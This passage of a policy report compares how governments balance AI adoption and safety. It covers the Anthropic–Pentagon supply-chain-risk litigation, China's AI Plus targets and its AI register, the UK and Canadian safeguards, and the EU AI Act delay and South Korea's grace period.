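Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on an AI news blog, media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

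The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits on those uses would have had little effect on it at first and would mainly have restricted what later officials could do.

There is little evidence that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely. The company showed that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. That is more plausible because Anthropic trains every new version, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

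The Pentagon's own adoption mandate makes tampering harder to catch. Because the department wants each new model within 30 days, it has less time to notice a change and has to trust the supplier more. If it kept one well-tested model for a year, it would depend little on the supplier's later choices.

Some of the judges who heard the case also had doubts about reliability. At a May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said there was a concern "that the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the supplier, whereas Anthropic treated it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Replacing Claude with another company's model would not solve the problem if that model is unpredictable too.

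### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

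| | San Francisco, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on military systems | A 2018 law on government supply chains |
| The risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Why Hegseth acted | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |
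| Less drastic options | No sign that the department considered any | The department could choose a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The rulings differ partly because they concern different statutes. Bot Mutiny reported that the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A supplier can therefore count as a risk if it shapes its model's behaviour through training, even for good reasons.

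The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin noted that the limits had been in place for two years and that Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" as soon as the argument became public. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here", which is odd if he thought the company might sabotage its own product. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, not about silencing Anthropic, which supports the majority's view. Anthropic's criticism and its refusal came so close together that the evidence doesn't fully show which one motivated Hegseth.

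Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought words such as "sabotage" limited the 2018 law to deliberate, deceptive subversion, which would exclude a company that openly enforces its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shared her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a possible means of coercing suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon, disagreed with Lin's ruling. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty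 that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

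For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run for it. But Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Contractors can therefore use Claude for unrelated work, though some may choose not to. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised them to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

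### Moving to other suppliers

While the cases continued, the Pentagon reduced its dependence on Anthropic, partly by increasing its approved suppliers from one to eight on 1 May. Michael said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. Having several suppliers also makes each one's usage policy less of an obstacle, since the department can switch to another supplier.

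In December 2025, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The dispute kept Claude off the platform.

On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department does not appear to have confirmed that it finished on time. Michael also said that users of the targeting platform Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in the switch going well.

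The Pentagon could have adopted Claude more widely by accepting the two limits. Instead, it gave up a model it already used so that it could buy AI without those limits. Anthropic kept the limits but lost the Pentagon, the customer they applied to.

### New contract terms

The June 2026 memorandum on national security AI turned this dispute into a general policy. It directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can end a contract *for default*, when the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or *for convenience*, which requires no fault.

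Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording does not clearly cover them. One of the policies is that no company should have "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system, but a contractual ban like Anthropic's did not give the company the technical capability to do that. A single refusal is also not a repeated pattern, although an agency could argue that insisting on the same limit in every contract is one.

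The General Services Administration (GSA), which also negotiates contracts on behalf of other agencies, wrote a separate AI clause that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty. A supplier could meet this requirement and still deliver a model that makes many errors. The government also keeps the right to evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content".

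After two rounds of public comment, GSA removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause and cut the list of principles. It could not drop the principles entirely, because a July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow them. Suppliers must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law professor who had criticised the Pentagon's strategy, welcomed the cuts and said the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable.

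The clause also protects data about how the government uses AI. Tillipman had suggested asking whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work this out even if no single record shows it. The final definition of "government usage context" uses nearly the same criteria. Suppose one office suddenly sends hundreds of queries about a particular port. The supplier's logs of those queries could together reveal a planned operation, even though each query might be harmless on its own.

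Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the final clause a "significant improvement", especially for government data. But he thought an official could use the language on objectivity "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Among suppliers, the Alliance for Digital Innovation saw many improvements but warned that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

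### Who bears the risk

Removing a supplier's limit does not make the model more reliable. While the limit applies, the military goes without a tool that might have worked. Once the limit is removed, the department decides whether to use the tool, and the people most at risk from a mistake are those whom a weapon wrongly targets or whose data a surveillance system wrongly collects. Commanders are still responsible for following the law, but investigating a strike afterward can't undo the harm.

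The number of decisions makes this harder to manage. According to a book on Project Maven that Kane and Chaudhry cite, the programme peaked at 5,000 targets in one day. At that volume, a 1% error rate would mean 50 mistakes a day, and checking each target for just one minute would take 83 hours of staff time. Anthropic's ban would have stopped a unit that used Claude from removing the human check to save those hours. Without the ban, only the law and the department's own policies limit the unit, and officials can waive some of those policies.

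A supplier that still had doubts could train its next model to refuse certain tasks. After the Washington ruling, the Pentagon might respond by designating the supplier a supply chain risk, so a cautious company may prefer not to bid.

"Any lawful use" terms also give more responsibility to the department's lawyers, who must decide whether a new use is legal, often under statutes that Congress wrote before the technology existed. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon did not expand its legal capacity to match the increase in suppliers. A legal use can still rely on a model that is not accurate enough for it.

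## National strategies that set adoption targets

The American policies discussed so far tell particular agencies what to do. A national strategy can set broader goals, such as having most of a country's people and companies use AI. In 2025, China, the United Kingdom and Canada each published a strategy that promotes AI and also calls for it to be safe. Only China's sets a percentage target for AI use across the country.

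### What China's 70% counts

On 26 August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its "AI Plus" opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025; English translation from Georgetown University). It told every province and ministry to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables.

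In the Chinese text of the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the rate covers devices, agents "and other applications" (等应用), so an ordinary chatbot might count. The Georgetown translation omits "and other applications", which makes it slightly narrower than the original. Matt Sheehan, who writes about Chinese AI policy, includes applications in his own translation (Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*).

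Neither version specifies what the 70% is a percentage of. It could be people, households, companies or devices sold, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how to measure it. The choice of measure could decide whether China meets the target. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 75 own an AI phone, 40 use an agent, and 35 do both. Counting everyone who does at least one gives 80%, which meets the target. Counting only those who do both gives 35%, and averaging the two rates gives 57.5%, both of which miss it.

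Three government departments have since launched a 2026 series of national standards that defines AI terminals, divides them into grades and sets out how to test them, according to China Electronics News. The standards should help officials decide whether a particular phone counts as an AI terminal, but not whether to measure adoption as a share of people or of phones.

The figures that China has published measure other things.

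| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| People who use generative AI | Over 700 million, or more than 50%, in the first half of 2026 |
| Internet users who bought smart devices online in the past six months | 38.7% |
| Larger manufacturers that use AI | More than 30%, June 2026 |

All three come from a report by the China Internet Network Information Center, summarised in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026) and *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (CCTV News, 2026). The centre had counted 602 million users, or just over 42%, in December 2025, according to *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026). Both percentages imply a denominator of about 1.4 billion, which is the whole population, including children.

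The share of users rose by about eight percentage points in six months, and at that pace it would reach 70% around autumn 2027. That would not show that the target had been met, because the number of users is a poor measure of the rate in the opinions. People can use a chatbot on an old phone, or own an AI phone and never use its AI features.

### China's safety duties and its AI register

The safety duties come near the end of the opinions. Under point 13, officials are to refine AI laws and ethics codes and "optimize" the systems for assessing and registering AI, which could mean stricter checks or faster ones. Point 14 calls for them to prevent risks from hallucinations, algorithmic bias and opaque models, and to set up monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. None of these duties has a numerical target or a deadline. Point 10 calls for better "fault tolerance" systems for trying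 out AI applications, which suggests that the State Council expects some trials to fail and does not want to punish people for the failures.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, coordinates the whole initiative, so it is responsible for both adoption and safety. The opinions do not specify which comes first if a deadline and a safety check conflict.

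China's firmest safety requirement for generative AI predates the opinions. Under interim measures from 2023, providers must register services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains. A company that offers its own model files it with the national internet regulator, while a company whose app only calls a filed model registers the app with the regulator's local office. Companies must then display the model's name and registration number.

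The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the totals for 31 October 2026, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for the end of 2025.

| | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |
| Increase in ten months | 497 (66%) | 520 (120%) |

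The regulator handled more services and apps in those ten months than in all of 2025, when it added 446 services and 330 apps. Filings also rose during 2026, from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October, though the spring holiday probably lowered the first figure.

Registration has not stopped companies from launching AI services, but the totals cannot show how strict the process is because they include only the services that were approved. The announcement gives no figures for refusals, abandoned applications or waiting times, so the faster pace could reflect more applicants, more efficient officials or easier checks.

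More than half of the additions in 2026 were apps that rely on someone else's filed model. This saves repeated work, as does the Pentagon's plan for its services to accept each other's approvals, but both have the same weakness. A model that answers general questions acceptably may still give dangerous advice when a company builds it into a medical app.

China also punishes misuse after launch. A national campaign against AI misuse has targeted impersonation, false information and harm to children, among other things. By September 2026 it had removed more than 5.61 million illegal items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps, according to *7亿用户之后* (2026), an article in the telecommunications newspaper 人民邮电报. The article does not report how many of these websites and apps had failed to register, so the campaign is evidence that China polices AI content, but it does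 not show that the register kept unsafe services off the market.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued a policy on AI agents jointly with the planning commission and the industry ministry. The policy's title refers to both "standardized application" and "innovative development" (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*, 2026). The regulator responsible for safety is therefore also helping to promote agents, which count toward the 70% target.

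### Chongqing's binding safety limits

Local governments have turned the national goals into their own targets. In December 2025 Chongqing, a city in south-western China, brought the 70% deadline forward by a year to 2026 and set a target of 80% for 2027 (重庆市人民政府办公厅, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, 2025). These targets give officials there more reason to hurry than the national goals alone would.

But the city's next plan treats safety more firmly than adoption. The 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), which the city government issued on 31 July, has a table of 13 indicators for 2030. Eleven of them, including a 90% use rate, are "expected". In Chinese planning this generally means a result that the government hopes for and encourages. Only two are "binding", which means that the government commits itself to achieving them, and both concern safety:

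- Illegal information must make up no more than 5% of training data.
- At least 90% of what models generate must pass an overall quality check.

These limits are narrow. The first concerns what goes into a model, and the second would let one output in ten fail. Neither measures whether a hospital's AI harms patients or whether a benefits tool treats claimants fairly. The plan also gives no 2025 figure for either limit or for the use rate, although nine of the other ten indicators have one. Still, both safety goals have a number, a date and a stronger legal status than the adoption goal.

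### Britain's 50 commitments

The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 urged the government to find promising AI tools, pilot them and scale up those that work. It also called for regulators to support growth. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) the same month, committing the government to 50 recommendations.

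A year later the department reported that it had met 38 of them, or 76%. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the progress update, is full of numbers about adoption:

- AI now assists with one-third of the health service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans.
- An AI note-taker called Minute supports 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities.
- The government aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030 and has delivered over one million courses.
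- A planned tool should halve the time for the simplest planning applications, with regional trials by May 2026 and national use from 2027.

The update's broadest goal, to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, has no measure or target date. Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, objects that the government mostly counts activity. If activity were success, he writes, "Britain would be leading the world" (Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*). His objection is fair for the number of courses delivered, which doesn't show how much people learned, but less so for the X-ray figure, which measures actual use of AI.

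Progress on regulation was slower. The law firm Lewis Silkin counted only half of those recommendations as met in its *AI report card update* (2026), and MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) also reported that only some were. One unfinished item is the AI Growth Lab, which would let companies deploy, under supervision, products "that current regulation hinders". The existing rules stay in force until it opens, so this delay held back adoption and is not a sign that safety was neglected. Regulators must also now publish plans for enabling "safe AI-powered innovation" and report on them every year, which gives them a dual mandate for safety and innovation.

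The 2025 spending review gave £240 million to the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute has over 100 researchers and has tested 30 frontier models. A separate £11 million fund supports companies that check other companies' AI. But the institute tests the most capable general models, and those tests do not establish whether a planning tool suits a particular council. The update sets a target for the time that tool should save but no limit on its mistakes.

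### Britain's missing transparency records

A more relevant safeguard for public services is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments that follow it publish a record of what a tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks it carries. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with them directly. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute.

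Compliance was poor at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported in March 2025 that the official website held only 33 records that January. In a 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, 37% of the 87 government bodies that replied were already using AI, typically for one or two purposes each. That is about 32 bodies with roughly 32 to 64 uses in total. The comparison is rough, because some of those uses fell outside the standard and some of the 33 records may describe tools from bodies outside the survey group.

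A department that ran a covered tool without a record failed to meet the safety requirement, and no official had to sign a waiver. The committee worried about the effect on public trust. It also blamed slow adoption partly on outdated technology, which made up an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems in 2024.

The department's progress update does not mention the transparency records. They were not an adoption achievement, and publishing more of them would not have helped a minister raise the score of 38 out of 50.

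### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025–2027, from March 2025, sets no target rate of AI use. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the internal management of federal departments, wrote it around four priorities: a central team of AI experts, secure and responsible use, training, and openness about how the government uses AI. The strategy's main safeguard predates it: the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019.

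Under the directive, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it deploys an automated decision system. The rule covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A department therefore cannot avoid the assessment by arguing that a person makes the final decision, an argument US agencies have used to reclassify tools.

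The assessment is a questionnaire with two scores. Questions about risk cover the system's design, its data, the kind of decision, and how serious and reversible the effects on people could be. Questions about mitigation cover precautions such as consultation, data quality checks and privacy protection. If *R* is the risk score as a percentage of the maximum and *M* is the same for mitigation, the final score *S* is

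*S* = 0.85·*R* if *M* is at least 80%, and otherwise *S* = *R*

The final score puts the system in one of four levels, each with its own safeguards.

| Level | Final score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
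| IV | 76–100% | Normally at least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

Higher levels also bring stricter duties to explain decisions, train staff and prepare a backup in case the system fails. At level IV, ministers outside the department must approve the system. None of the US civilian safeguards requires this kind of outside approval.

Suppose a benefits tool has a risk score of 56%. With a mitigation score of 79%, it is at level III, and a person must make every final decision. If the department raises the mitigation score to 80%, the final score falls to about 48% and the tool moves to level II, where it may decide cases by itself. The discount rewards real precautions, as intended, but a single answer can determine whether a person must make the final decision. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so an official with a deadline has a reason to answer in the tool's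 favor.

Publication is the main check on a department's assessment answers, because readers can compare them with what the department says elsewhere about the tool. This check works only for systems with a published assessment, and to judge compliance, an outsider would also need a full list of the systems the directive covers. The directive is also not set in statute, and the Treasury Board could relax it.

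### Are adoption goals easier to measure?

The theory of divided effort predicts that officials may neglect safety if adoption goals usually have numbers and safety goals do not. The goals below are the main ones in the three strategies and their accompanying policies, along with Chongqing's.

| Goal | Number | Date | Owner | Budget for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adoption** | | | | |
| China: use of AI devices, agents and applications | 70%, then 90% | 2027 and 2030 | Planning commission coordinates | No figure |
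| Chongqing: the same | 90% | 2030 | City government | No figure |
| UK: faster planning decisions | 50% less time for simple cases | National use from 2027 | Central government | No figure |
| UK: fastest adopter in the G7 | None | None | Central government | No single figure |
| Canada: wider use in federal departments | None | Strategy runs to 2027 | Treasury Board Secretariat | No figure |
| **Safety** | | | | |
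| China: monitoring, warning and emergency systems | None | None | Planning commission coordinates | No figure |
| Chongqing: training data and output limits | At most 5%; at least 90% | 2030 | City government | No figure |
| UK: testing of frontier models | None | None | AI Security Institute | £240 million for the institute |
| UK: transparency records | One per covered tool | No deadline for a full set | Each department | No figure |
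| Canada: impact assessments | One per covered system | Before launch | Each department | No figure |

Three of the five adoption goals set a numerical target for a whole country, city or service, as does one of the five safety goals. This supports the hypothesis, though ten goals from three countries are too few to establish a pattern. The table understates the difference in Britain, where the update has many more adoption figures, such as the 10 million workers.

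Funding appears to favour safety, because the only safety goal with a budget has a large one. For comparison, the British update lists £40 million for robotics centres and a scheme to help manufacturers adopt technology. But other adoption spending goes through departments and the health service, so the update does not allow a fair comparison of total spending on safety and adoption.

The hypothesis looks weaker if a duty that applies to each tool counts as measurable. Canada has no national percentage target for safety, but anyone can check whether a particular system had a published assessment on the day it went live. China's adoption goal has two percentages and two dates, but nobody outside the government can check it yet because the State Council has not defined the denominator. For a single tool, the Canadian safety requirement is therefore easier to enforce than the Chinese adoption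 target.

Chongqing is the clearest counterexample because its safety limits are numerical and binding, while its adoption target is not binding. But there is no figure for 2025, so the city could report in 2030 that 90% of AI output had passed the check even if the share was just as high, or higher, before the plan began.

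## Safety duties postponed by law: the European Union and South Korea

Canada's Treasury Board could relax its own rule on impact assessments. A duty in a statute is harder to escape, because officials usually cannot waive it unless the statute lets them. An organisation that wants relief has to persuade the legislature to change the law, normally for everyone. In July 2026, European Union (EU) lawmakers postponed the main safety duties of the AI Act, days before they were due to apply. South Korea's safety duties took effect, but the government held back the fines.

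### What the AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. It aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Its most detailed duties cover two groups of *high-risk* systems. Stand-alone systems operate in sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Embedded systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

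A company that sells a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the rules. Some organisations that use these systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for embedded ones, according to a table by FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg.

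Lawmakers left much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. Once the EU recognises a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool, for example, has to decide for itself how accurate the tool must be and may have to defend that decision to a regulator.

### From an adoption strategy to a delay

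In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its Apply AI Strategy to spread the use of AI. On 19 November it published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would delay the AI Act's high-risk duties and amend other parts of the Act, partly so that Europe could "pursue an AI-first approach safely".

In its spring 2025 consultation on the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission asked in the same questionnaire how to speed up AI adoption and which EU digital rules were causing problems. It used the answers when it planned the changes. This is a sensible way to find badly designed rules, but people rejected by a faulty hiring tool are unlikely to answer a survey about adopting AI.

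The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the standards were late. Governments had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would carry out conformity assessments, and official guidance was missing. The Commission argued that keeping the original date would raise costs and slow innovation.

Under the proposal, the Commission would have issued a decision confirming that adequate standards, specifications or guidance existed. The duties would have started six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and 12 months after it for embedded ones. If no decision came, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

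The European Parliament preferred fixed dates, and the final law uses the two latest dates in the Commission's proposal. This gave companies certainty, but the Commission lost a power over timing similar to OMB's power over extensions. The duties also can no longer start early if the standards are ready. Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that they were ready, the stand-alone duties would have applied from July, five months sooner than under the final law.

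The Commission estimated that its changes could save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million. It did not prepare a formal impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept for the delay, since lawmakers could have compared a six-month postponement with a 16-month one. The memorandum accompanying the proposal also contained no estimate of the harm the duties might have prevented during the delay.

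### The votes and the objections

Two European Parliament committees backed the delay in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They wanted to deal with the late standards, but the press release *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* also listed the aim to "stimulate take-up of AI by EU companies". The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

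Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a text early on 7 May (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support fell from 89% of those voting or abstaining in March to 65% in June. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the Patriots for Europe group refused to back the compromise and that French members of the Renew and Socialist groups largely abstained. The totals do not show how many of these members thought the text weakened the Act too much and how many thought it weakened the Act too little.

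The two members who steered the text through Parliament described it differently in *AI Act*, a European Parliament press release on the final vote. Arba Kokalari said lawmakers were "pressing the pause button" on the Act and cutting red tape. Michael McNamara said the changes were meant to provide legal certainty and preserved the Act's structure.

Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that the changes weakened safeguards for fundamental rights, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Parliament hits pause on high-risk AI rules and bans nudifier apps*. The EU's data protection bodies issued a joint opinion in January 2026. One proposed change fell within their field because it let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect bias in AI. The Commission had proposed allowing this where "necessary", but the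 final law allows it only where "strictly necessary". The law does not link the stricter wording to the joint opinion.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) made the opposite criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the delay only postpones those demands. If she is right, companies will face the same excessive duties in December 2027, whether or not standards are ready.

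The member states approved the law on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission's proposal and six days before the deadline it postponed. The law firm Garrigues' summary, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, described this timing as "the very last minute". By then, companies that had prepared for August had paid for work that slower competitors could put off.

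### What lawmakers delayed, weakened and left alone

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text, made these main changes.

| Duty | Before | Now | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| Embedded high-risk systems | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Delayed by 12 months |
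| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 | Delayed by four months |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it is sufficient | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level | Weakened |
| AI as a "safety component" | Broad definition | Leaves out AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people or property | Narrowed |
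| AI in machinery | Under the AI Act | Under machinery law, with consistent protection due by August 2028 | Moved |
| Banned practices | Most bans since February 2025 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material, from 2 December 2026 | Strengthened |

The core requirements for high-risk systems did not change in substance. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that other provisions still took effect in August 2026, including the transparency rules for new systems and the Commission's powers to penalise makers of general-purpose models.

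Parliament and the member states softened two of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty on staff knowledge from companies altogether, but lawmakers kept a softer version. The Commission had also wanted to end public registration for systems that work in a high-risk area but that their makers consider low-risk, for example because they only do preparatory tasks. This exemption is the EU's version of reclassification, and the maker itself decides whether a system qualifies. Lawmakers kept the registration duty with a shorter form, so outsiders can still see who has claimed the exemption. But lawmakers also moved machinery out of the Act and narrowed the definition of a safety component, neither of which the Commission had proposed.

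The final law also gives the Commission's AI Office more power over AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The Commission is now responsible for both promoting AI adoption and enforcing the rules on some of the most widely used systems. It estimated that the new work, as originally proposed, would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other jobs.

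### How a delay can become an exemption

The new dates also give companies more time to qualify for an exemption that was already in the Act. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The final law clarifies that selling a single unit before the date is enough to cover later units of the same model.

Suppose three companies sell similar hiring tools to private employers and never redesign them.

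| First sale | Original law | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| March 2027 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt |
| January 2028 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

For the second tool, a 16-month delay has become an exemption with no end date. Software companies update their products often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption through redesign. But the rule gives a company a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid large changes, including ones that might make the tool safer.

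Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which applies even if nobody redesigns them. Under the original date, a tool for public authorities that went on sale on 3 August 2026 would have had to comply immediately. It now has almost four years. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but some government systems could lawfully run without the high-risk safeguards for two years after that.

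### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Bordoloi (2026) wrote in *South Korea Passes World’s First AI Laws* that the act could be seen as both a bold step in governance and a possible brake on development. According to 新浪网's *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考* (2026), the supporting rules have two tracks. One requires labels on AI-generated content and a system for managing high-impact AI, a Korean category separate from the American one. The other promotes the industry, for example by giving it priority in public procurement.

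The government has spent the Act's first year issuing guidance and setting up the system instead of punishing violations. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, regards this approach as a model for other countries. AWS has an interest in light enforcement because it sells AI services, but the approach has advantages. A small company that accidentally mislabels its output can correct the error without a fine, and officials can learn which rules confuse people before they start punishing anyone.

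South Korea's grace period suspends fines but leaves the duties in place, while the EU's delay postpones the duties themselves. A Korean company that ignores a rule already in force is breaking the law even if it is not fined. During the EU's delay, a European company can launch a hiring tool without the high-risk safeguards and not break any of the postponed rules. The difference could matter to a court, or to a customer checking whether a supplier meets its legal duties.

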